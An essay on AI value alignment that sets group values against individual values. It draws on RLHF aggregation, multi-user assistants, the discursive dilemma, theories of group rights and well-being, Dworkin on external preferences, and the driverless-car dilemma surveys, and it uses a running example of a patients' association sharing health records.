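# Comparing Group Values with Individual Values in the Design of AI Systems

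## Where AI design sets group values against individual values

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make artificial systems act in accordance with human values. Some of these values belong to particular people, such as a patient who wants to keep her medical history private. Others belong, or seem to belong, to groups, such as a hospital, a profession, a nation, or humanity as a whole. Individual and group values often agree, but when they don't, designers have to compare them. This is hard because designers usually learn about the two by different methods and in different units, and the information they gather sometimes concerns different things altogether.

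### Values, preferences, interests and groups

A value is something a person or group considers important, such as honesty, privacy, or medical progress. An individual value is something one person considers important, and it need not be selfish. For example, a person may care about strangers' wages. A group value is one that somebody ascribes to a group. It may be a summary of what the members think, a commitment they have made together, or a good that exists only when shared. The group may be loosely connected, like a country's adult population, or formally organized, like a company with a board and bylaws.

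A preference is a ranking of options by a person or group. It is evidence of their values, but is not itself a value. An interest is what makes things go better for someone, whether or not they prefer it. For example, a patient may value privacy, prefer to withhold her records from researchers, and have an interest in the treatment those researchers may find. If a designer records only her preference, the record is accurate but leaves out her value and her interest.

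Researchers seldom distinguish group values from individual values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback, so the figures describe that tradition, which produced today's chatbots, better than they describe all thinking about AI and ethics.

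### From "what we desire" to "whose values"

Early statements of the aim were vague about whose purposes counted. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that a machine's purpose should be the one "which we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles, a later statement of aims for the field, refer to "human values". Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 of "the user's intentions". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares these statements and points out that desires, values and intentions are different targets. The statements also differ in whether these belong to "we", humanity or the user.

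Gabriel considered six things an AI system might follow, mostly for the case of one person using one machine. A system that follows instructions may do exactly what it was asked with terrible results, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misguided or cruel. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour may harm them, and people who have had little often learn to want little. Better information doesn't solve the problem, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Following a person's interests avoids many of these problems, but theft may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to steal.

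Even this analysis of one person involves other people, because some of our preferences concern how others live, for instance in their sexual lives. A system that automatically counted such preferences would restrict those people's freedom. Considering the group's interests instead doesn't remove the difficulty. Gabriel gives the example of a society that could avert violence by scapegoating an innocent person, which might serve the collective interest but would still be wrong.

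The remaining option was values, which Gabriel took to mean what the system morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". The "or" is important because it leaves open whose definition counts. Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. He explored three ways to find them. People might converge on human rights for different reasons; they might ask what they would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own beliefs; or they might combine their views by voting or some other aggregation rule. This is an advance, because people who will never agree about religion may still agree on a procedure. But someone still has to decide in what form each person's view, and each group's, should enter the procedure.

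### Three places where designers face the comparison

The best-known way to teach a language model how to behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator recruited by the developer picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the further one answer scores above another, the more likely an annotator would be to pick it. The developer then trains the first model by trial and error to write answers that earn high scores from the reward model, which replaces the annotators at this stage.

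Pooled feedback is the first place where AI design sets group values against individual values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF began as a method for learning from one person, yet developers almost always apply it to choices from many annotators. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, the standard reward model learns the same gap in score as it would from a single hesitant annotator who chose A 70 times out of 100. The gap doesn't show whether 30 people firmly disagreed or one person wavered. This is the basis for the objection in *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, that standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise to average away.

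Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a group value of a sort, since one score summarises many people's preferences. Who those people are depends partly on who happens to be recruited. When Long Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF on OpenAI's model GPT-3, they acknowledged that they had aligned it to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers. If such a group over-represents some part of the population, the model inherits the skew. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this as a general risk of RLHF.

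Personalisation adapts a system's behaviour to one user instead of pooling many users' values, but group and individual values can still conflict, because a user may want something that the surrounding community's rules forbid. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have proposed "personalisation within bounds" as the remedy, in which users adjust the model as they like so long as they do not breach certain community values or rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites the proposal as evidence that values and preferences form a hierarchy, with the community's values on top. Someone must still set the bounds, which could be strict enough to leave users nothing to personalise.

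Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that serving individuals well is not evidence that a model represents a population well, or vice versa. In their example, a city asks whether to expand car-free streets, and 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that gives the three answers in those proportions represents the city perfectly, but it gives a resident who wants no change the answer she agrees with only one time in five. A model that has learned her opinion serves her well but gives a city planner no information about the other residents.

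A third conflict between group and individual values can arise when several people share one assistant. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but came to involve other people, such as relatives in family conversations and friends planning something together. Some of these people never use the assistant themselves. Their words or data reach it through someone else, so their values are at stake, but the system has nowhere to record them.

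Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the difficulty to training. The usual chat format has a single slot for "the user", and RLHF usually boils preferences down to a single score. They write the shared assistant's task as choosing, among the actions that the rules allow, the one that makes this sum largest:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U measures how well the action serves one user, and each w is the priority that user receives. The weights come from outside the formula, so it includes a comparison between users but doesn't determine how to make it. This is why *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes reconciling people's values as a normative and social choice problem, "not merely an optimization problem".

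Even with the weights fixed, models follow instructions less accurately when users disagree. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks the same assistant to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. Under the test's rules, the assistant should follow the higher authority when requests conflict. The researchers measured how accurately each model carried out the instructions it should have accepted. When requests clashed rather than agreed, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The best model overall, GLM-5.3, lost only three points. Yang and colleagues invented the users and set the right answers themselves, so the test measures how well models follow a given ranking of people, not whether the ranking is fair.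 Most families and associations have no such ranking.

### Why preferences suit persons better than groups

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist". In this view, a system serving one person is aligned if it satisfies that person's preferences, and a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Much recent criticism starts with the fact that this approach treats a group only as a sum of individuals.

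One problem is that these methods draw on the theory of rational choice, in which a preference ordinarily means a person's judgement about which outcome would be best for that person alone. Many preferences, such as a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality, make no sense apart from other people. Trade-offs are another problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a single score works tolerably well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because a person usually knows how much cost to trade for how much quality. In a group, one member may bear the cost while another enjoys the quality, and nobody can make that trade for both unless they have given someone the authority.

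*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) extends the criticism to institutions. Li argues that preferences centre on the individual and are therefore poorly suited to steering systems that groups will use. In her hospital example, training may lead nurses to stress holistic care and speaking up for the patient, and physicians to stress accurate diagnosis and treatment, while both professions accept the same principles of medical ethics. A designer who pools the preferences of all staff may lose sight of what distinguishes the two professions. The example is an illustration and not a finding, but it shows how a tally of preferences leaves out the standards that people in a role often answer to but did not choose.

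Smart and colleagues report that most of the 94 papers they reviewed took an individual rather than a collective approach to values, but this is among their weakest results, so it remains uncertain how lopsided the research is. Their readers agreed on that item only 61% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.028. The finding that preferences stand in for values is much firmer, with 85.5% agreement.

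Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to the critics. Developers usually ask RLHF annotators which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, rather than which they would like for themselves, so the annotators' choices are evidence about a shared standard. On this reading, the practice is less individualist than the theory behind it. The reply is limited, however, because the standard is still inferred from the judgments of particular people. If most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, the model will probably learn to overlook it too, because their judgments will outnumber those of the people it harms.

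### The patients' association and five conditions of a fair comparison

In a hypothetical case, a patients' association with 100 members runs an AI system that may share their pooled health records with researchers. Sharing benefits 60 members by 1 unit each and harms the other 40 by 2 units each. The association endorses sharing in its charter. Whether the system should share the records depends on how one compares the group's values with those of its individual members.

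A fair comparison of group values with individual values has to meet five conditions. Both must concern the same object and lie on a common scale, and whoever gathers them must ask for them in a comparable way. Each person must count once, and there must be a stated rule for who decides.

A group value and an individual value can turn out to be about different things more easily than one might expect. The charter may endorse sharing records as a general policy, while the 40 members stand to lose something from one particular release. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar mistake in RLHF. Suppose a developer asks people whether they would personally enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developer learns what they would enjoy, but not whether they think such a model would be right, all things considered, including the writers' claims. Comparing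 their answers with a group's rule on copyright would therefore compare what people enjoy with a judgement about what is right.

The wording of a question can also make group and individual values appear to differ. "What do I want?" prompts a person to answer for herself, from the personal standpoint, while "What should we have?" prompts her to answer for everyone affected, from the collective standpoint. A member of the association could honestly answer "keep my records private" to the first question and "we should share" to the second. If the charter came from a debate on the collective question and the members' figures came from a private survey on the personal one, some of the apparent conflict between the association and its members may be due to the wording.

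The numbers in the case are assumed to be on a common scale, so that a loss of 2 to one member is twice the size of a gain of 1 to another. Real designers have no way to measure gains and losses on such a scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that comparisons between people are possible: if one person avoids a small inconvenience by not wearing a mask and another falls severely ill as a result, nearly everyone can tell which matters more. But they argue that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility cannot provide.

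Adding a group's value to a sum of individual values can count people twice. If the members voted for the charter, its endorsement already contains their views, so a designer who adds the charter's weight to the gains of the 60 counts some people as members and again as the association. Overlapping groups produce the same error. Wu and Bodhwani note that a population's answers can be rebuilt from the answers of its groups, weighting each group by its share, only if every person belongs to exactly one group. If a designer adds up "women" and "members over 65", a woman of seventy is counted twice.

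The last design choice is the rule for who decides, which might give the decision to the majority, to the charter, or to each member over her own record. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will, and that even when they do, the majority's preference may conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may side with the person who writes most assertively or whose role appears most often, so leaving the rule unstated does not keep the system neutral. They propose basing authority on ownership, delegation or consent, in a form that outsiders can audit, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions.

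## What a group value is, and whether it counts in addition to its members' values

The charter of the patients' association endorses sharing health records with researchers, so one might say that the association values sharing. This could mean four things. It could be a summary of what the members value, or a description of the full range of their values. It could also refer to a commitment the association made through its own procedures, or to a good that the members can enjoy only together, such as their trust in one another. A designer needs to know which meaning applies before she can decide whether the association's value counts in addition to its members' values.

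### Summaries and distributions

The simplest group value is a summary that somebody makes by combining the members' individual attitudes under an aggregation rule, such as majority voting or averaging. List calls this an aggregate attitude in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. The members don't have to know each other or do anything together. For example, we can say that a generation of teenagers likes a website even if they have only their age in common. The pooled score in RLHF is a group value of this kind.

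An aggregate attitude depends on the rule used to combine people's attitudes as well as on the people. In the patients' association, the majority gains from sharing, and so does the median member, who stands in the middle when all 100 line up from the largest loss to the largest gain. But the gains add up to 60 units and the losses to 80, so the total is −20 and the average is −0.2. The association therefore favours sharing by two common rules and opposes it by two others. List argues that the association has no real aggregate view until someone has chosen a rule. The political scientist William Riker made the same point about elections when he denied that a "will of the people" exists apart from the voting procedure that generates it.

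List separates aggregate attitudes from common attitudes, which every member holds and knows the others hold. If all 100 patients thought that researchers should never sell their records, and knew the others thought so too, they could appeal to that view when arguing with one another. They could not appeal to a majority view that only a pollster knew about. But no one is outvoted when an attitude is common, because every member holds it.

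A designer can put off choosing a rule by keeping the full distribution, which for the association is 60 members at +1 and 40 at −2. This avoids a weakness of averages that Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, illustrates with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. One population has 100 moderately well-off people. Another has 99 unhappy people and George, who is so well off that the second population has the higher average. If the 100 score 5 each, while the 99 score 1 each and George scores 500, the averages are 5 and 5.99, but it would be odd to conclude that the second population is doing better. The distribution makes the difference obvious, but the designer still needs a rule, because even a system that knows exactly how views on sharing vary has to either share the records or withhold them.

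A summary or distribution of the members' values contains nothing beyond those values, so a designer who has counted every member has no separate group value to add.

### How a group can reach a verdict that its members reject

A commitment is different, because a group can arrive at one that doesn't match what its members think about the same question. Suppose the association appoints a panel of three, Ana, Ben and Carla, to decide on one release of records. They agree that the association should share the records if sharing is both useful to research and safe for patients, and only then. Each of them answers three questions:

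| | Sharing is useful | Sharing is safe | Share the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three have applied the rule correctly. Yet one majority finds sharing useful, another finds it safe, and a third votes against it. Together, these results contradict the rule that all three members accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court cases and to Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2002 mathematical treatment.

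Grandi also identifies exactly which rules allow majority voting to produce such contradictions. Any two majorities on a panel have at least one person in common. If a rule links only two questions, as in "share only if it is safe", someone in both majorities gave the majority's answer to both questions. Her answers obey the rule, so the majority's answers do too. The panel's rule links three questions, and three majorities may have nobody in common. Here, Ana and Ben find sharing useful, Ana and Carla find it safe, and Ben and Carla oppose it.

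The same problem arises when members give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median estimates of output per worker and number of workers multiply to 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Using averages also produces two different figures for GDP, 3,090 billion and about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List note that anyone who combines the judgements of several AI agents faces a similar problem.

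The panel can restore consistency by voting only on whether to share the records, in which case it withholds them. Or it can vote on usefulness and safety and apply the rule to the results, in which case it shares the records although two of its three members think it should not. Now suppose the panel also requires that sharing be lawful, and that Ana doubts only the usefulness, Ben only the safety and Carla only the lawfulness. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the panel shares the records even though every member opposes it.

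Voting on reasons still has an advantage for an organisation that has to answer for its decisions. The panel can tell patients why it shared the records and apply the same findings to the next request. But the method encourages tactical voting. In the original panel, Ben believes that sharing is useful but unsafe, and he can block it by voting that it is useless.

List suggests that verdicts reached from reasons in this way are better understood as potential corporate attitudes, meaning attitudes of the group as an agent, than as summaries of what members think. The members' judgements still determine the verdict, but their answers to the question at issue aren't enough to work out what it will be. A charter may therefore contain information that a survey of members leaves out.

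Only some groups can have commitments of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it can form beliefs and desires, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. Companies, churches, states and voluntary associations can do this. The philosopher Peter French contrasts such organisations with aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop, and observes that an organisation remains the same one when members leave and others join. The users of a chatbot are much closer to the people at the bus stop, so a developer who announces what "our users" have decided is usually reporting her own summary of their views.

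### Goods that people can only enjoy together

A group value can also be a good that nobody can have alone, such as friendship, a team game or a lively party. One person can enjoy these only if others do too. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls them participatory goods. Clean air is different, because each resident of a town breathes it separately and would benefit just as much if nobody else did. Charles Taylor wrote of "irreducibly social goods", and argued against the utilitarian habit of treating all value as something that individuals possess. According to teaching notes on his essay from Northern Arizona University, he objected that things satisfy people in the particular ways they do only because of a background understanding that a culture has developed.

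The association might hold meetings where people with the same illness support one another. If releasing records made members wary of speaking openly, the meetings would be worth less to all of them. A designer who asked each person only how she felt about her own file would miss this loss.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the preference models behind much AI design also make collective goals hard to express. In education, for example, political pressure focuses debate on raising test scores, while the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. They want to replace preference rankings with "thick models of value", which would record why people value something and how it fits into their shared practices. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

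A good that people can have only in common can still be good for them as individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can have a common culture in isolation, but that the interest in it belongs to the individuals who share it. Such goods give a designer more to measure, but they do not necessarily require her to consider the group as a party in addition to its members.

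### Whether a group can hold rights of its own

The group might still be another party if it had rights of its own. A group right is one that a group holds as a group, such as a nation's right to govern itself, if there is such a right. A student's right to use the university library isn't a group right, because it belongs to her, even though she has it only as a member of the university.

Philosophers understand group rights in two ways. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity, much as a person would. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and the group has no moral standing apart from theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first as "its" right and the second as "their" right.

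Some interests seem to belong to a group before they belong to its members. A football club that aims to win has an interest in fielding its best players. If one member is playing badly, the club's interest is to drop him, and he shares that interest as a member, though as a person he would much rather play. The corporate conception can explain this case easily. It holds that his interest as a member derives from the club's, so adding up the members' interests can't produce the club's interest.

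Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of the collective conception. On his view, a collective right exists when the interests that people have in a public good, as members of a group, together justify placing a duty on someone, and no single member's interest would be enough to justify it. In a city with dangerous traffic, for example, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways may not oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all its pedestrians together might.

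Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, argues that this account doesn't give groups rights of their own. She first considers whether sharing could add weight to an interest that is too weak to create a duty by itself, but finds this mysterious. An orchestra can produce something greater than its separate instruments because they play different parts, whereas people with a shared interest are like an orchestra playing one note, which only gets louder. If sharing did produce a new and weightier interest, that interest would belong to the group itself, and Raz's supporters would have to accept the corporate conception they wanted to avoid.

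The other possibility is that many weak interests add up. Preda accepts that together they can justify a duty, just as one might have a duty to save many people from paralysis instead of saving one person's life. But interest theorists usually hold that rights come first and explain duties, whereas this argument has to establish the duty before it can derive a right. Even if a right does follow, the people who benefit are individuals, so the natural conclusion is that each of them has a right. Nothing about a cycle path, for instance, prevents one cyclist from having a right to it. Preda doesn't deny that groups can have rights, but she concludes that a genuine group right needs an irreducible group interest, not just interests that individuals share.

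One reply to the last step is to suppose that one citizen alone had the right that her nation govern itself. Her compatriots would live in a self-governing nation because she was entitled to it, and she would have a power over their lives that they lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people resist this idea because they assume moral equality, and that this assumption does more than the nature of the good to make it plausible that citizens hold such a right together.

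The outcome of this argument makes little difference to a comparison of values. Whether patients hold a right jointly or each holds a separate one, its weight comes from their own interests. The association is an additional claimant only on the corporate conception, which requires that something can be good or bad for the association itself.

### Whether things can go well or badly for a group

Wiland sets out four views of a group's well-being. The first is that it doesn't exist, because only individuals can be well or badly off, and talk about the welfare of a crowd waiting for a shop to open is just shorthand. The second is that it is some mathematical function of the members' well-being, such as an average. The third is that it depends partly on how the members are doing and partly on whether the group achieves its mission. The fourth is that it has nothing essential to do with the members'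 well-being, as when one measures a company's success by its profits and market share. Wiland does not choose among these views, and thinks that different ones may suit different kinds of groups. A designer who already counts the members' well-being has something more to count only if the group's well-being depends on something other than theirs.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, argues that organised groups have well-being by applying the leading theories of what is good for a person to groups. According to desire theories, a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. Companies and charities have goals and plan how to reach them, and on a functionalist view, a state is a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. So if satisfying desires is good for those who have them, some things are good for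 companies. Other theories list goods such as achievement and knowledge, and groups can achieve things. Takahashi also points out that if a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, all its employees and shareholders are better off, but it doesn't follow that the company is better off.

Most philosophers who write about well-being believe that only a being capable of conscious experience can be well or badly off, and that groups lack this capacity. Takahashi grants, for the sake of argument, that groups lack consciousness, but disputes that well-being requires it. The most obvious argument for the requirement would be that only conscious experiences affect well-being, but he points out that most theorists reject this. For example, someone can be worse off because her friends secretly despise her, even if she never finds out. He proposes a weaker requirement that keeps some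 connection between well-being and consciousness while allowing groups to have well-being.

The example of the secretly despised person shows that something outside a conscious person's experience can be bad for her, but Takahashi needs to show that something can be bad for an entity with no experience at all. His positive argument also assumes that the same theory of well-being holds for every subject, which an opponent will deny. Even if the argument works, a designer would still have to decide how much a group's well-being should count. Takahashi treats that as a separate question, and is inclined to give groups only partial moral status.

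According to Collins's *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, philosophers who study group agency usually hold that groups can act wrongly and deserve blame, but that nobody can wrong or benefit them in their own right, because groups are not sentient. Collins thinks this combination is unstable. Complex machines can also meet the functional tests for agency, yet people don't consider them blameworthy, which she attributes to their lack of sentience. She concludes that if groups deserve blame, they must have something like sentience, which she believes they acquire from their members. They could then also have a limited range of moral rights whose existence depends on human attitudes and actions.

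Collins also distinguishes between having a right and having a fundamental right, which is useful even to people who reject her conclusion. A right is fundamental only if its justification doesn't depend on anyone else's rights or interests. A company's right to buy property may be real, and may not break down into the rights of its employees and owners, but its whole justification could still be that it serves human beings. An AI system can therefore respect a company's contracts or an association's charter without treating the organisation as something that matters for its own sake.

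### Individualism, its critics and relational ethics

Normative individualism is the view that only individuals ultimately matter morally. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, divides it into the claims that real human beings are what ultimately matter and that each has, at least initially, equal importance. The view doesn't cover how to explain social events, so one can accept it and still believe that classes or nations shape history. List and Pettit defend the reality of group agents and are also normative individualists. Collins reports that they hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or, more generally, for sentient beings.

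Rovane (2014) argues that List and Pettit can't consistently accept both group agency and normative individualism. In her view, rational unity makes something a single agent, and achieving it always takes effort. A whole group can achieve it, and so can a part of one human life. When a group does, its members typically stop being fully unified agents across their whole lives. Normative individualists, by contrast, treat each human being as a ready-made unit. But her argument concerns agency, so an individualist can grant that the boundaries of agents shift and still hold that pain and frustration occur in human beings, who therefore remain the ones to care about.

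Lyon's criticism is more modest and more useful in practice. He accepts that individuals are the ultimate source of moral concern, but denies that every evaluation has to be about individuals. For example, norms about what women and men should do at home and at work affect people who have not been born. Nobody can list those people or calculate the effect on each, but one can ask whether women's position as a group is improving. A study that measured a policy only by its effects on identifiable individuals would miss this. In the patients' case, people who will fall ill later have a stake as well as the 100 current members. An association that speaks for future patients therefore has a claim that is missing from the current members' figures, and an individualist can accept the reason for it.

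Other critics reject individualism outright. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović defends "value-collectivism", the view that a group can have value that doesn't depend on what it contributes to its members' well-being. He applies this to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but not to companies or trade unions. Communitarians often argue instead that some communities help make their members who they are. Marlies Galenkamp argues that only groups with this kind of solidarity can hold rights. Michael McDonald holds that people form a group for moral purposes when they understand themselves as bound by obligations to one another. On McDonald's view, the association's value would lie in those bonds, and neither a board vote nor a survey average would be enough to establish it.

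Ubuntu, a family of ethical ideas from southern Africa, also starts with relationships. A Nguni saying associated with it is usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons". The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti developed a strong version of a related African view, in which someone becomes fully a person by taking part in a community and meeting her obligations to others. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, objected that this gives the community too large a role. He thought that people are social by nature but have individual rights and can reflect on their community's practices and reject them. Thaddeus Metz has proposed an Ubuntu-based account of right action that centres on relationships in which people identify with one another and care about each other's wellbeing.

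Someone who took Ubuntu seriously would start by asking what sharing the records would do to the relationships between the 60 members who gain and the 40 who lose, rather than whether to add the association's value to its members' values. The 60 would damage the community they were acting for if they pushed the sharing through without listening to the 40, and the 40 would damage it too if they refused even to discuss a treatment that others needed. A relational view can therefore support either the majority or the minority. Designers would find it hard to use because it offers no score. A system that followed it would have to know how the members reached their decision and how they treated each other, and records of preferences seldom include either.

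### Counting the same person twice

However these disputes are resolved, a designer who wants to include a group's value has to check that she hasn't already included it. Suppose for now that the units in the patients' case are comparable between people. The members' gains and losses add up to −20, so the charter reverses the result only if its weight exceeds 20 units, which equals the combined gains of 20 members. If the 60 members who gain from sharing also adopted the charter, giving it a weight of 20 has the same effect as counting each of them one and a third times. Their total rises from 60 to 80, which exactly balances the losses of the other 40, and any greater weight decides the case in favor of the 60.

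The charter may still reflect something that the members' figures leave out. It may protect future patients, keep a promise to researchers, or support the trust that the evening meetings depend on. The designer can list each of these as a separate reason and ask how much it matters. If she can't find any such reason, the charter's weight comes only from the members she has already counted. Someone who accepts the corporate conception could say that the association's own good also gives the charter weight, but they then have to show what that good is, apart from what the members want from the association.

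An individual's figure can also have a hidden overlap with the group's. Wiland thinks a person may be better off simply because a group she belongs to is thriving, as when a scholar's life goes better because her department does well. If each supporter's gain of 1 unit partly consists of the association's success, a designer who adds the association's well-being counts that success twice. To avoid this, the designer would have to ask members to separate what they gain personally from what they gain through the association, which many would find hard.

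Overlapping groups can reverse the result even with no charter involved. Suppose the designer adds up the totals of two sections of the association instead of surveying the whole membership. The 45 research volunteers all gain from sharing, so their total is +45. Of the 80 long-standing members, 40 gain and 40 lose, so their total is −40. Together the sections include everyone, and their totals add up to +5, which favours sharing. But 25 of the members who gain belong to both sections. When the designer counts them only once, the total is −20 again. Real groups overlap far more than this, since almost any group is part of larger ones and contains smaller ones.

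Preferences about other people's lives are a subtler source of double counting. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished them from personal preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes the distinction, a personal preference is about what I do or get, while an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that giving everyone equal consideration means counting personal preferences and ignoring external ones. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from both her own wish to swim and her admirers' wish that she swim.

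In the patients' case, suppose the association has 30 employees whose own records are not at stake. They admire members who volunteer for research, and each would be pleased, by 1 unit, to see those members get what they want. If the designer counts the employees' pleasure, the total moves from −20 to +10 and the records go to the researchers. The 40 members who lose 2 units each would lose as much as before, but they are now outweighed because the other members have more admirers. In the same way, a despised minority could lose its case merely because many people wished it harm.

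Dworkin's rule is hard to accept in full, however, because it also excludes altruism and solidarity. A parent's hope that her child will recover is an external preference, as is a healthy member's wish that sicker members get a new treatment. A designer who applied the rule strictly would describe a community's values as if its members cared only about what they themselves do and get. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses altruistic and antisocial preferences separately in his treatment of "laundering", which means screening out some preferences before adding up the rest. But anyone who keeps the altruistic preferences and discards the antisocial ones needs a moral standard that the preferences themselves can't supply.

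One can also deny that counting external preferences is double counting. Each employee of the association expresses one preference, and the designer counts it once. If the designer ignored it, the employee would count for nothing. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but Dworkin was concerned with how much weight each person's share of benefits gets, and his critics with whether each person has an equal say. A designer dividing up benefits has good reason to exclude external preferences. She has much less reason to do so when she is asking what rule everyone should live under, because she is then inviting people to think about others.

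The difference matters for RLHF because annotators often compare answers to requests that somebody else might make. If a developer treats their choices as preferences, most are external, and Dworkin's rule would exclude much of the data. The developer can keep the data by treating the choices as evidence about a shared standard. But then the choices can't be used to measure how much the annotators would gain, and they shouldn't be added to figures that do measure personal gain.

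## How the question asked changes the answer

When an annotator prefers one answer to another, she may be telling the developer what she wants for herself or what she thinks people in general should get. This depends largely on whether the developer asked her to answer from the personal or the collective standpoint. Her two answers can differ without contradicting each other, because from the personal standpoint she decides only what happens to her and takes everyone else's behaviour as given, while from the collective standpoint she decides for everyone at once, including herself.

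If a group's answer to the collective question conflicts with its members' answers to the personal one, the conflict may therefore arise only because the questions differ. Experiments on driverless cars indicate roughly how large this effect can be.

### Driverless cars for other people

If ten people step in front of a driverless car that can't stop in time, the car can either hit them or swerve into a barrier and kill its one passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys that asked 1,928 Americans about cases like this. In the first survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car and rated how likely they were to buy it. When they imagined a relative with them, the median rating was 50 out of 100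 for a car that would protect them both and 19 for one that would sacrifice them both.

The fourth survey is the most informative because the same 267 people judged the same car in three ways. They divided 100 points among ways of programming a car, once by how moral each was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and once by how likely they were to buy such a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for comfort with other people's cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying one.

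Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to do what would leave everyone worse off if they all did it. Suppose every resident of a town owns one car, and each car has the same small chance, p, of meeting a crash like this. If all the cars protect their passengers, each crash kills ten pedestrians, so every resident's chance of dying is 10p. If all the cars swerve, it is p. Everyone therefore has a reason to want a town full of self-sacrificing cars. But whatever the others drive, a resident who switches to a protective car lowers her own risk of dying by p and puts other people in more danger. She can therefore consistently want a town of self-sacrificing cars and a protective car for herself.

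What people want for other people's cars is an external preference. It isn't quite a collective judgement, because it leaves out their own car, and it is partly self-interested, since everybody is sometimes a pedestrian. Bonnefon and colleagues came closest to a fully collective question when they asked whether the law should require such sacrifices. In the fifth survey, average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, respondents gave a median likelihood of 59 out of 100 for buying an unregulated car, and 21 for buying one that the government had required to minimise casualties. Some of this may be reluctance to let a government decide who dies rather than a change of mind about what is right. Even so, reporting the 76% as "the public's value" means choosing one of four questions, when the other three would have given different results.

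The personal answer also depends on whom people imagine in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents in the third survey who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, and that people make most car journeys alone. Rahwan's claim to MIT News, in *Driverless cars*, that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs" is therefore too strong. Much of what looks like self-interest in these surveys may be concern for one's family.

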